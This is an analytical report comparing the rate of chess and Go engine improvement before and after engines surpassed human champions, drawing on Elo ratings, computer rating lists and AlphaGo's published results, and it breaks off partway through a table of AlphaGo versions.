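# How fast chess and Go engines improved before and after surpassing human champions

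## How engines play, how their strength is rated, and when they passed humans

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. In chess, each player tries to trap the other's king. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more of it than the opponent. Programs that play these games are called engines. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957 and the first Go program from 1968, and for decades good human players easily beat engines at both games. Chess engines overtook the best humans between 1997 and 2006, and Go engines did so in 2016 or 2017. Both have kept improving since.

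Each game's history therefore has two parts. Catch-up is the improvement from an engine's first games to the level of the best human. Frontier expansion is the improvement after that. At least one difference between them might affect the speed of progress. During catch-up, programmers could learn from people who played better than their programs, by hiring grandmasters as advisers or feeding in records of expert games. Once engines had surpassed everyone, programmers had no stronger human players to learn from. Whether progress then slowed, continued at the same pace or sped up depends on how strength is measured as well as on programming, so it helps to know what an engine does and how people rate its strength.

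### Looking ahead and judging positions

An engine has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluation function estimates how good a position is without looking further.

The evaluation function in a traditional chess engine is mostly a sum. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual piece values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The engine then adjusts the total for factors such as how far the pawns have advanced, how freely the pieces can move and how well the king is sheltered. People chose these terms, and in later engines massive testing set their weights. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for only one move, so engines play out the pending captures before evaluating the position.

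The search works backwards from the positions at the end of each line, on the assumption that the engine will pick the move that is best for itself and the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found that move A leads to a position worth 3 after the opponent's best reply. It then examines move B, and the first reply it tries leaves a position worth only 2. The engine can skip the remaining replies to B, because the opponent can already hold B to 2, which is worse for the engine than A.

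A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 36 choices at every turn, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means examining 36^10 positions, or about 3.7 million billion. In the best case, alpha-beta search cuts this to roughly 6^10, or about 60 million. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second, so it would have needed about seven months to examine the full number and less than a second to examine 60 million. Later engines prune even more, mainly by doing shallower searches of moves that looked poor at first, and Regan puts their effective number of choices per turn below two. Unlike plain alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can miss a good move, but the extra depth has more than made up for the mistakes.

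Hand-written formulas worked much less well in Go, so Go programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that spends more effort on moves that have done well so far. It repeats four steps, which *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. In that order, the program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, adds that position to its tree, plays random moves from there and notes the outcome, and updates the record of every move on the path. After enough repetitions, it plays the move it has sampled most. The program needs no evaluation function because it uses the results of the random games instead.

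AlphaGo and the engines that followed it added neural networks, which learn from examples what a good position looks like. The cleanest version is AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the network takes in a position and returns two things: an estimate of the final result, and a probability for each legal move. The estimate replaces the random games. The probabilities tell the search where to look first. At each step down the tree the program picks the move with the highest value of

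Q + C × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

a rule that *Chess AI* (2021) sets out in full. Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for it, and C is a factor that grows slowly as the search goes on. Take a position after 100 simulations. A move with a probability of 0.2 that the search has never tried gets a bonus of 0.2 × 10 / 1, or 2, times C. A move with a probability of 0.4 and 39 visits gets 0.4 × 10 / 40, or 0.1, times C, so by now its results count for far more than the network's first guess.

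The two designs balance search and evaluation very differently. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play Stockfish, then the leading alpha-beta chess engine with a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, yet Stockfish won none of the 100 games. Later versions of Stockfish adopted part of the neural-network approach with NNUE, a small network that evaluates positions fast enough to run inside alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. An engine can therefore improve separately through better search, better evaluation or faster hardware, and developers can trade one against another.

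### What an Elo rating measures

Most of the evidence on how fast engines improved comes as Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A rating is a number computed from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If one player stands d points above the other, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0.

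| Rating gap d | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score of the stronger player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.91 |

So a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula doesn't predict how many games will be drawn, so that score could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. After a tournament, a player who scored more than the formula predicted gains rating points, and one who scored less loses them.

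The rating scale has no fixed zero, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so it makes no sense to call a 3,000-rated engine "twice as strong" as a 1,500-rated one. If two groups of players never play each other, their results also cannot show how a 2,800 in one group compares with a 2,800 in the other.

That second gap seriously limits comparisons between engines and people. Engine ratings mostly come from rating lists, tables computed from games that engines play against one another under fixed conditions, while human ratings come from human tournaments. The link between the two scales depends on notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions. Regan estimates that these total only in the low hundreds over forty years, with about a dozen at most for any one major version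 of a machine.

### When chess engines passed the best humans

In May 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at standard tournament speed. It had lost to the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996, though it won the first game. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the machine, the team prepared for the rematch by building a more powerful evaluation function, improving the endgame databases and hiring additional grandmasters as advisers. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, also credit its special search chips, its many processors working in parallel and its use of a database of grandmaster games. In the rematch, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½.

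Deep Blue's win is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Under the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 points. If Kasparov had won the last game, Deep Blue would have been 58 points behind. Kasparov also complained that the IBM team could study hundreds of his games while he saw none of the machine's recent ones. He asked for another match, IBM refused, and Deep Blue never played again.

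AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a study by a group that researches the pace of AI progress, therefore sets the 1997 match aside and uses ratings. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the first engine rating above the human record, which was then Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014. But the engine and human ratings come from separate pools. Rybka earned its 2902 against other programs, on a list tied to human ratings only by games that much weaker engines had played against people years earlier. A lead of 51 points means an expected score of 57%, and a modest error in aligning the two scales would erase or double that lead.

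Regan tried a third approach, which rates players by their moves rather than their results and so needs no shared pool. He used a strong engine, Rybka 3, to analyse the games of well-known matches, then converted the size of each player's errors into a rating with a model fitted to thousands of human games. The table shows his ratings, the match scores and the Elo gap that each score would imply.

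| Match | Engine's score | Gap implied by the score | Engine's moves (Regan) | Human's moves (Regan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 of 6 | −120 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ of 6 | +58 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
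| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 of 6 | +120 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

The engine's moves score higher than the human's in every row, including the match that Kasparov won comfortably. This does not reliably show that engines had passed humans by 1996, because the error bars overlap in every match. The method also in effect measures how closely moves resemble Rybka 3's, which presumably raises other engines' scores. Regan notes that it captures accuracy better than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent, so human champions who steered for positions that computers handled badly would get little credit for it.

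The matches after 1997 seem to favor the later date, at least for programs on computers that anyone could buy. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, and Kasparov drew two matches with commercial programs in 2003. Engines then pulled ahead quickly. In 2005 Hydra, which still ran on special hardware, beat the world number seven, Michael Adams, 5½–½. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz running on a machine with two ordinary Intel processors, although one of his two losses came from overlooking a checkmate in one move.

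The crossing date, when engines became stronger than the best human, therefore depends on the test. It is 1997 if beating the champion once is enough. It is 2005 or 2006 if a program on ordinary hardware has to be reliably better, which is the more defensible reading of "stronger". Counting from 1957, catch-up took 40 years if the crossing date is 1997 and 49 years if it is 2006. Frontier expansion has so far lasted 29 or 20 years, respectively.

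### When Go engines passed the best humans

In Go, the candidate dates for when engines passed humans are only fourteen months apart. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, calls the best player of the previous decade. Neither side had a head start. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. Lee won the fourth, in which he played a move that commentators called brilliant (move 78, counting both players' moves) and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) took this loss as a sign that AI had not completely outstripped humans. A 4–1 score implies a lead of about 240 Elo points, but one more loss for AlphaGo would have reduced that figure to about 70.

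After the Lee match, DeepMind kept working on AlphaGo, which trained on millions of games against itself (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*). In early 2017 it played a series of unofficial games online under the name Master. In Wuzhen that May, it won all three games against Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese world number one, and DeepMind decided to retire it from competition (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017).

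Three games are weak evidence, since a player of exactly Ke's strength would win three in a row against him one time in eight. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concedes that the result does not prove AlphaGo was better overall, and so relies on a later match between programs. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke played in May, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version had been weak enough to win only a little over 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have beaten him more than half the time. This assumes that a lead over another program carries over in full to games against a person, which may not be true. But the conclusion would fail only if most of the 360 points vanished or Ke was far better than a 3–0 defeat suggests. Grace settles on 2017 as the year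 programs passed humans, which seems right, though 2016 is reasonable if beating Lee is enough.

Grace's sources suggest that Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Go programs took about 49 years to catch up with the best humans, from the first program in 1968 to Ke's defeat in 2017, which happens to match the longer figure for chess. They have had less than a decade since then to improve beyond human level.

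### Four ways to compare the speeds

This report compares how fast engines improved during catch-up, before they surpassed human champions, with how fast they have improved during frontier expansion, the period since. Measuring either rate requires a unit of improvement and something to divide it by, and there are at least four candidates.

- Rating points gained per year. This is the easiest to calculate and covers the longest period, but 100 points near the top may not represent the same improvement as 100 points lower down. Silver and colleagues point out, for instance, that frequent draws between strong players compress the scale in chess.
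- The computing power an engine needs to reach a fixed strength. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. In 2009 a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000, and Regan's method rates its moves at 2905 ± 165, about level with Deep Blue's. This yardstick separates better programs from faster machines.
- The size of the handicap at which a strong human can still hold an engine. In chess the engine starts without one of its pieces, and in Go the human starts with extra stones on the board. Games of this kind tie engines to people again long after even games have become pointless.
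- The gain per unit of research effort, whether that means programmers' time, test games or the computing spent on training. An engine could improve at the same pace each year only because more people and more machines were working on it.

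## Chess ratings from 1984 to 2026

The longest record of engine strength is the rating list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept from 1984 to the end of 2023. It covers 22 years before Rybka 1.2 passed the human rating record in 2006 and 17 years after. The top engine's rating rose by about 58 points a year until 2006 and about 48 a year from 2006 to 2020, and then almost stopped rising. The mild slowdown after 2006 and the stall after 2020 are both less certain than these figures suggest, because the slowdown depends heavily on one machine from 1984, and in other tests engines kept gaining well after 2020.

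### The Swedish list

The association's testers played engines against one another at the pace of human tournaments, with 40 moves in two hours and then 20 in each further hour. For games between PC programs they connected two computers, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* describes, so neither program could slow the other down. They usually gave each program an opening book, a file of prepared first moves, so the ratings measure program and book together. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) covers 164,540 games played through the end of 2023 by 440 "computers", each a particular program on particular hardware.

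Hardware improved along with the programs. Most of the early leaders were dedicated chess computers, with the board and the program in one box. PC programs took the lead in the 1990s. The last leader, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), is a free program based on AlphaZero's design and ran on a graphics card.

| End of year | Leader | Hardware | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | chess computer, 4 MHz | 1631 |
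| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | chess computer, 12 MHz | 1827 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | chess computer, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium PC, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon PC, 1.2 GHz | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon PC, 1.2 GHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | four-core PC, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | four-core PC, 2.4 GHz | 3221 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | four-core PC, 2.4 GHz | 3366 |
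| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | eight-core PC, 3.6 GHz | 3573 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | graphics card | 3586 |

The top rating rose by 61 points a year from 1984 to 1997, 54 from 1997 to 2006, 48 from 2006 to 2020 and 4 from 2020 to 2023.

Many charts of progress in computer chess use this same series, so their agreement with one another adds no evidence. For example, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses only SSDF figures, and its compilers read the values up to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video.

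### How much the crossing date matters

The answer hardly changes with the crossing date. It changes a good deal with the years in which the count starts and stops.

| Crossing date | Catch-up from 1984 | Catch-up from 1985 | Frontier expansion to 2020 | Frontier expansion to 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 45 |
| 2006 | 58 | 51 | 48 | 40 |

*Rating points per year, from the SSDF's year-end leaders.*

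Measured from 1984, chess ratings rose roughly a sixth more slowly after engines surpassed human champions than before, up to 2020, whichever date is used for the crossing. Measured from 1985, the difference nearly disappears, because that year the Mephisto Amsterdam, which had a much faster processor, entered the list 196 points above the Novag machine that led in 1984. The only reason to start in 1984 is that the list began then. Because the difference depends on a single year's leader, it is weak evidence of a slowdown, and a steady gain of about 50 points a year until 2020 describes the list just as well.

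The year 1997 is also a poor year to divide this series, because Deep Blue never appeared in it. The leader at the end of 1997 was HIARCS 6.0 at 2418, more than 400 points below Kasparov's record of 2851. The SSDF mostly tested programs and machines that people could buy, and those passed the best humans in 2005 or 2006, so the second row is more meaningful.

Even the 2006 crossing date depends on the list's link to human ratings, which the association last calibrated in 2000. If that calibration left the list 100 points too low, the top program passed Kasparov's record in 2002; if it left the list 100 points too high, the program passed it at the end of 2008. With a 2002 crossing, ratings rose 63 points a year before it and 45 a year from then to 2020. With the 2008 crossing, the rates are 67 and 28, a much sharper slowdown, because the largest jump in the series then falls before the crossing.

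The calibration could also have put a step into the series. A uniform shift leaves the rates unchanged only if the earlier year-end figures moved by the same amount. The top rating rose by just 13 points between 1999 and 2000, after a rise of 134 the year before, so the 2000 figure could include a downward adjustment that the earlier figures lack.

### Before 1984

Counting from 1957, chess programs had been catching up with human champions for 27 years when the Swedish list began in 1984. The evidence for those years is poor. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* starts earlier, with a program Alan Turing worked out on paper in 1951, and describes progress since then as "fairly regular", but it relies on general histories for this and gives no ratings.

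A few machines earned ratings in American tournaments. Mac Hack, a program from MIT, played at around 1,400 to 1,500 in 1967, and Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, reached about 2,250 in 1983. These ratings imply a gain of roughly 50 points a year. However, they are based on small numbers of games and appear mostly in popular histories. The American scale also doesn't exactly match the Swedish one.

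The SSDF series began in 1984 at 1631, which was the level of a home machine. Judging by Belle, the strongest machine in the world was probably several hundred points better. If Deep Blue played at about 2850 in 1997, as Regan's analysis of its moves suggests, the best machines of any kind gained roughly 43 points a year between Belle and Deep Blue. This rough estimate suggests that the SSDF list's fast early rise came partly from cheap machines catching up with expensive ones.

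### The jump of 2008 and the flat years after it

The top rating on the list rose by 303 points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, from 2935 to 3238. That was 45% of its total gain between 2006 and 2020. It rose by an average of 48 points a year over the whole period, but by 28 a year with 2008 excluded.

AI Impacts examined the 2008 jump as part of a wider search for sudden leaps in technology. It assumed that the top rating follows a straight line, then calculated how many years of progress at the past rate each new leader added at once. It looked for discontinuities of ten years or more and found none between 1984 and 2018. The 2008 jump was equivalent to about four years. The top rating had risen about 57 points a year since 1984, so the jump of 303 points represented a little over five years of progress, one of which was expected anyway. A ten-year discontinuity would have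 required a jump of more than 600 points.

This is good evidence that chess engines improved without any enormous leap, at least on this list. AlphaZero never appeared on it, but its 64–36 win over Stockfish 8 in 2017 implies a lead of only about 100 points, or two years' progress. The test is a poor way to tell whether progress slowed, because the slope of a series could halve over twenty years without a discontinuity.

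In 2008, the testers moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a four-core machine, and Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1. An earlier analysis by Katja Grace, quoted by AI Impacts, roughly separates the effects of these two changes. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at about that time. Two other groups of testers, CCRL and CEGT, had not changed their hardware, and their lists also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, but by about 120 points less. So the new machines probably account for around 120 of the 303 points and Rybka 3 for around 180. Even 180 points would be the largest gain of any year since 1985.

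The top rating then stopped rising. Deep Rybka 3 and its successor led the list for five years, while the leader's rating slipped from 3238 to 3221. The programs did not get weaker. The association recalculated every rating as new results came in, which can shift an old program's rating by tens of points. For example, *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) lists Deep Rybka 4 at 3193 on the same four-core machine, 28 points lower than a decade earlier.

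Meanwhile other engines overtook Rybka. *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (Hair, 2013) gives the CCRL list of March 2013, which covers about a million games. Houdini 3 led with 3320, followed by Critter with 3224, Stockfish 2.3.1 with 3215 and Rybka 4.1 with 3202. Houdini never led the SSDF list at the end of any year, presumably because the SSDF did not test it. Houdini's 118-point lead over Rybka equals about two years' progress at the usual rate. The flat years on the SSDF list therefore reflect which engines the SSDF tested at least as much as a real pause. Progress was still slower than before, since engines took five years to make about two years' usual gain.

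### After 2020

The Swedish list slows most sharply in its last stretch, from 48 points a year to 4. Part of the slowdown comes from how the year-end figures are chosen. Each is the highest of several uncertain ratings, and the top engine has often had some luck in its first few hundred games. Stockfish 12 led at the end of 2020 with 3573, but by the final list, after more games, the same program on the same machine was rated 3547. Lc0 0.29.0 became the first program above 3600, with 3610 after 297 games (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023)), but had fallen to 3586 after 600.

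Comparing both ratings from the final list is fairer because that list uses all the results. The gap between Stockfish 12 and Lc0 0.29.0 on it is 39 points, or 13 a year. Some published tables of the list's leaders also show an older version of Lc0, 0.26.3, for both 2022 and 2023, which understates the progress at the top of the list. In Sandin's own lists, version 0.28.2 is first in 2022, and version 0.29.0, with a neural network from January 2023, is first in 2023.

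Thirteen points a year is still slow, and the error margins are wide. Stockfish 16 was in second place with a rating of 3582, plus or minus about 50 points, after only 200 games. It had drawn its 40-game match against Lc0 20–20.

Stockfish's developers test each release against the one before, and the gains they report differ greatly from those in Sandin's ratings. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) collects the developers' figures. The table sets them beside Sandin's ratings for the same versions on the eight-core machine.

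| Stockfish version | Released | Reported gain over previous version | Final SSDF rating | SSDF gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | December 2018 | about 50 | 3502 | – |
| 11 | January 2020 | 50 | 3529 | 27 |
| 12 | September 2020 | about 130 | 3547 | 18 |
| 13 | February 2021 | at least 35 | 3569 | 22 |
| 14 | July 2021 | no single figure | 3556 | −13 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 3573 | 17 |
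| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 3582 | 9 |

The reported gains from version 10 to version 16 add up to about 300 points, even without counting version 14. The Swedish list shows a gain of 80. The difference is greatest for version 12, which replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with the NNUE network. Its developers announced that it won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing each side once. Press reports at the time estimated the gain at about 130 points, but the Swedish list shows 18, which is less than the error margin.

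Stockfish 16 beat Stockfish 8, from 2016, by 28–12 in a 40-game match for the Swedish list, which implies a lead of 147 rating points. But the reported gains over those seven years add up to nearly 400 rating points, which would predict a score of about 36–4. Forty games is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a score eight points lower than predicted.

Adding up the gains from release tests does not predict how the versions will perform at tournament pace with their own opening books. The gains were still real, since an engine that wins ten game pairs for each one it loses is plainly better than its predecessor. The usual explanation for the mismatch is that draws compress rating differences. On the blitz list of CCRL (2026), the ten leading engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games.

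Later versions show the same pattern. The developers reported a gain of up to 46 points from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17 in 2024, but CEGT (2024) put version 17 only 5 points above version 16, at 3663. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Barua (2024) noted that CCRL's list for longer games ranked a development version from June 2023 above version 16.1, and version 17 lower still. Barua blamed the list for being out of date, but it seems more likely that the differences between versions had become too small for it to measure. The gaps are somewhat wider in very short games. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* puts version 18 at 3804, 28 points above version 17.1.

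Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish (2026), it gains up to 44 points on version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. "Up to" suggests that 44 is the best result from several tests, but it is close to the gains of 45 to 50 points that the developers reported for versions 9, 10 and 11, before Stockfish used neural networks. The gain per release has hardly shrunk by this measure, which compares only successive versions of one program.

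Large rating gains still happen. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network design that added over 100 points to Leela, and notes that major engine releases rarely gain more than 50. With this design, Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

By November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3650 on CCRL's list for games of 40 moves in 15 minutes. The 64-point difference between this rating and the SSDF's 3586 from 2023 does not measure improvement, because the two lists have separate zero points. Ratings also differ between CCRL's own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and at 3829 for a related variant.

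The first Stockfish, from 2008, was far behind Rybka 3, the leading engine of the time, so Stockfish's early gains came from catching up and can mislead about how fast the best engines improved. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) puts that first version at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a rise of 945 points, or about 55 a year, with no sign of a slowdown after engines passed humans.

### Old and new engines on equal hardware

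Hardware changes are the largest complication in the Swedish SSDF rating list, which held hardware fixed only in stretches, not through both periods. Its top engines gained 38 points a year on the same Athlon machine from 2001 to 2007, 16 a year on the four-core machine from 2008 to 2016, and 43 a year on the eight-core machine from 2017 to 2021. The list has no comparable stretch before 1997.

CCRL's lists come closer. As Banks explains, the testers scale their time limits to a reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K, so someone with a faster computer gives the engines less time. They have also tested many old programs. That puts an engine from the 1990s and one from the 2020s on nearly equal terms, except that some engines use several processor cores and others only one. These are four engines from CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, with approximate release years:

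| Engine | Released | Cores | Rating | Gain per year since the engine above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebel Century | about 1999 | 1 | 2501 | – |
| Rybka 4.1 | 2011 | 4 | 3212 | 59 |
| Houdini 6 | 2017 | 4 | 3520 | 51 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 2025 | 8 | 3792 | 34 |

The rate of improvement seems to fall, but the extra cores inflate Rybka's gain over Rebel Century and, to a lesser extent, Stockfish's gain over Houdini. Comparing single-core engines avoids this. Reckless 0.9.0, on one core, was rated 3766 in May 2026. That is 1,265 points above Rebel Century, an average gain of just under 50 points a year over more than 25 years.

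Hair's list from March 2013 splits that period in two. Komodo 5, also on one core, was rated 583 points above Rebel Century, which leaves nearly 700 points for the 13 years since. The gains in the two halves look about equal, given a wide margin of error. Rybka 4.1 led Rebel Century by 642 points on the 2013 list and by 711 on the 2026 list, so subtracting across the lists could easily be wrong by 70 points. Hair also shows only the best configuration of each engine, and a single-core Houdini 3 would probably have been rated above Komodo 5, which would move some of the gain into the earlier half.

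Another comparison covers the years before 1999. Ed Schröder programmed both Mephisto Gideon Professional, which dates from the early 1990s, and the later Rebel Century. On equal hardware, Hair rates Rebel Century only 68 points higher, perhaps ten points for each year between them. By contrast, the leaders of the Swedish list, which ran on increasingly fast computers, gained 359 points between 1993 and 1999.

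If Schröder's programs were typical, software alone improved much faster after engines passed humans than in the last few years before, which is the opposite of what the Swedish list suggests. However, two programs by one person are weak evidence. Neither was necessarily the best engine of its year, and a program from the 1990s may make poor use of a processor many times faster than any its author could test it on.

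## Go ratings from the first programs to KataGo

Go has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list, which covers the years before and after engines surpassed human champions on roughly one scale. A rating history for Go has to combine handicap games against people, DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo, and results from servers where engines play one another. These scales differ, but the overall trend is clear. For most of the period before they caught up with the best humans, Go programs gained about one amateur rank a year. From October 2015 to October 2017, successive versions of AlphaGo surpassed the best humans and gained about 1,000 Elo points a year, at least five times the rate of the previous decade. Progress has been slower since then, though until 2021 it was probably still faster than before AlphaGo.

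### Ranks, stones and points

Go players ranked themselves long before anyone used Elo ratings. A player who has just learned the rules is about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks continue up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

Amateurs use their ranks to set fair handicaps. A 3-dan player who gives a 1-dan player two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are only a quarter to a third of a stone apart. Countries and online servers award ranks by their own standards, so a 2-kyu player in one place may be only 5 kyu in another.

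The European Go Federation converts ranks into ratings at 100 points for each amateur rank and 30 for each professional one, which puts a 9-dan professional at 2,940. These points differ from chess points. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point lead always gives an expected score of 64%. The federation's formula gives a higher expected score for the same lead among stronger players, who turn small advantages into wins more reliably.

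| Weaker player's rank | European rating | Expected score for an opponent 100 points higher | Equivalent lead in standard Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 kyu | 100 | 62% | 87 |
| 6 kyu | 1,500 | 68% | 134 |
| 1 dan | 2,100 | 73% | 174 |
| 5 dan | 2,500 | 78% | 217 |
| 7 dan amateur or 1 dan professional | 2,700 | 81% | 248 |

Except among near-beginners, a gain in European points therefore looks smaller than the same gain would in standard Elo points.

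### From 1968 to 2015

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but how well it played is unknown. Ratings for the next two decades are mostly informed guesses. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects estimates from David Fotland, author of the successful program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early figures are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

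Better evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program then played trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about 6 dan on the European scale, for prizes that grew as the program's handicap shrank. The record handicap fell by slightly less than a stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change for three years in another period.

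At the end of 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, won two of its three games against such trainees with an 11-stone head start. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* takes this as evidence of a level of about 6 kyu, assuming that a stone is worth one rank at every level. This estimate may be generous, since people who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps than usual, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

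Grace estimates that Go programs improved by an average of one stone a year, or 100 European points, over the three decades up to 2013. Thompson, Ge and Manso found a similar average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s onward in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They inferred each program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the handicap, then used the European conversion to turn ranks into Elo points.

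The figure of 84 points a year has two weaknesses as a measure of how fast programs caught up with humans. It includes AlphaGo, so it covers some progress after programs surpassed the best players. The top ratings also seem to come from a different scale. Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and the leading human, Shin Jinseo, at 3,800, but the European table gives a 9-dan professional only 2,940. So comparing 84 with the 50 or so points a year in chess doesn't show that Go programs improved 1.7 times as fast. But the estimate supports Grace's finding that programs gained roughly a rank a year.

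The pace varied around that average. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs could use them to search deeper. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, gave Go programs a way to use the extra power. By 2009 some could hold low dan ranks on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other. In 2011 the program Zen reached 5 dan there in games at 15 seconds a move. In 2012 it beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a five-stone handicap. Grace found that Zen's KGS rank rose by close to one dan a year.

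Progress then seems to have slowed. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* puts the best programs just before AlphaGo at about amateur 5 dan, the rank Zen had already reached in 2011. Zen's 2011 rank may overstate its strength, because it came from very fast games, which suit computers. The operator of the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where engines play one another, also says progress was slow from 2006 to 2012 (Yamashita, 2020, in *CGOS max rating graph*). CGOS was closed from 2012 to 2015, so it has no ratings for the last years before AlphaGo.

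The rate of improvement from 2006 to 2015 depends mainly on how strong the best programs were in 2006. If they were still at Handtalk's level of 6 kyu, ten ranks below 5 dan, they gained 111 European points a year over the next nine years. If they had already reached 3 kyu, they gained 78 a year. In standard Elo points, the scale used for AlphaGo's ratings, these rates are about 183 and 136 a year.

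### The AlphaGo versions

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated DeepMind's four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament at five seconds a move. They published the ratings in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 Nature paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. The dates below are when each version played its best-known games or, for Zero, when DeepMind announced it.

| Version | Best-known result | Date | Rating | Gain | Hardware in the tournament |
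| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against the European champion, Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | – | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs |
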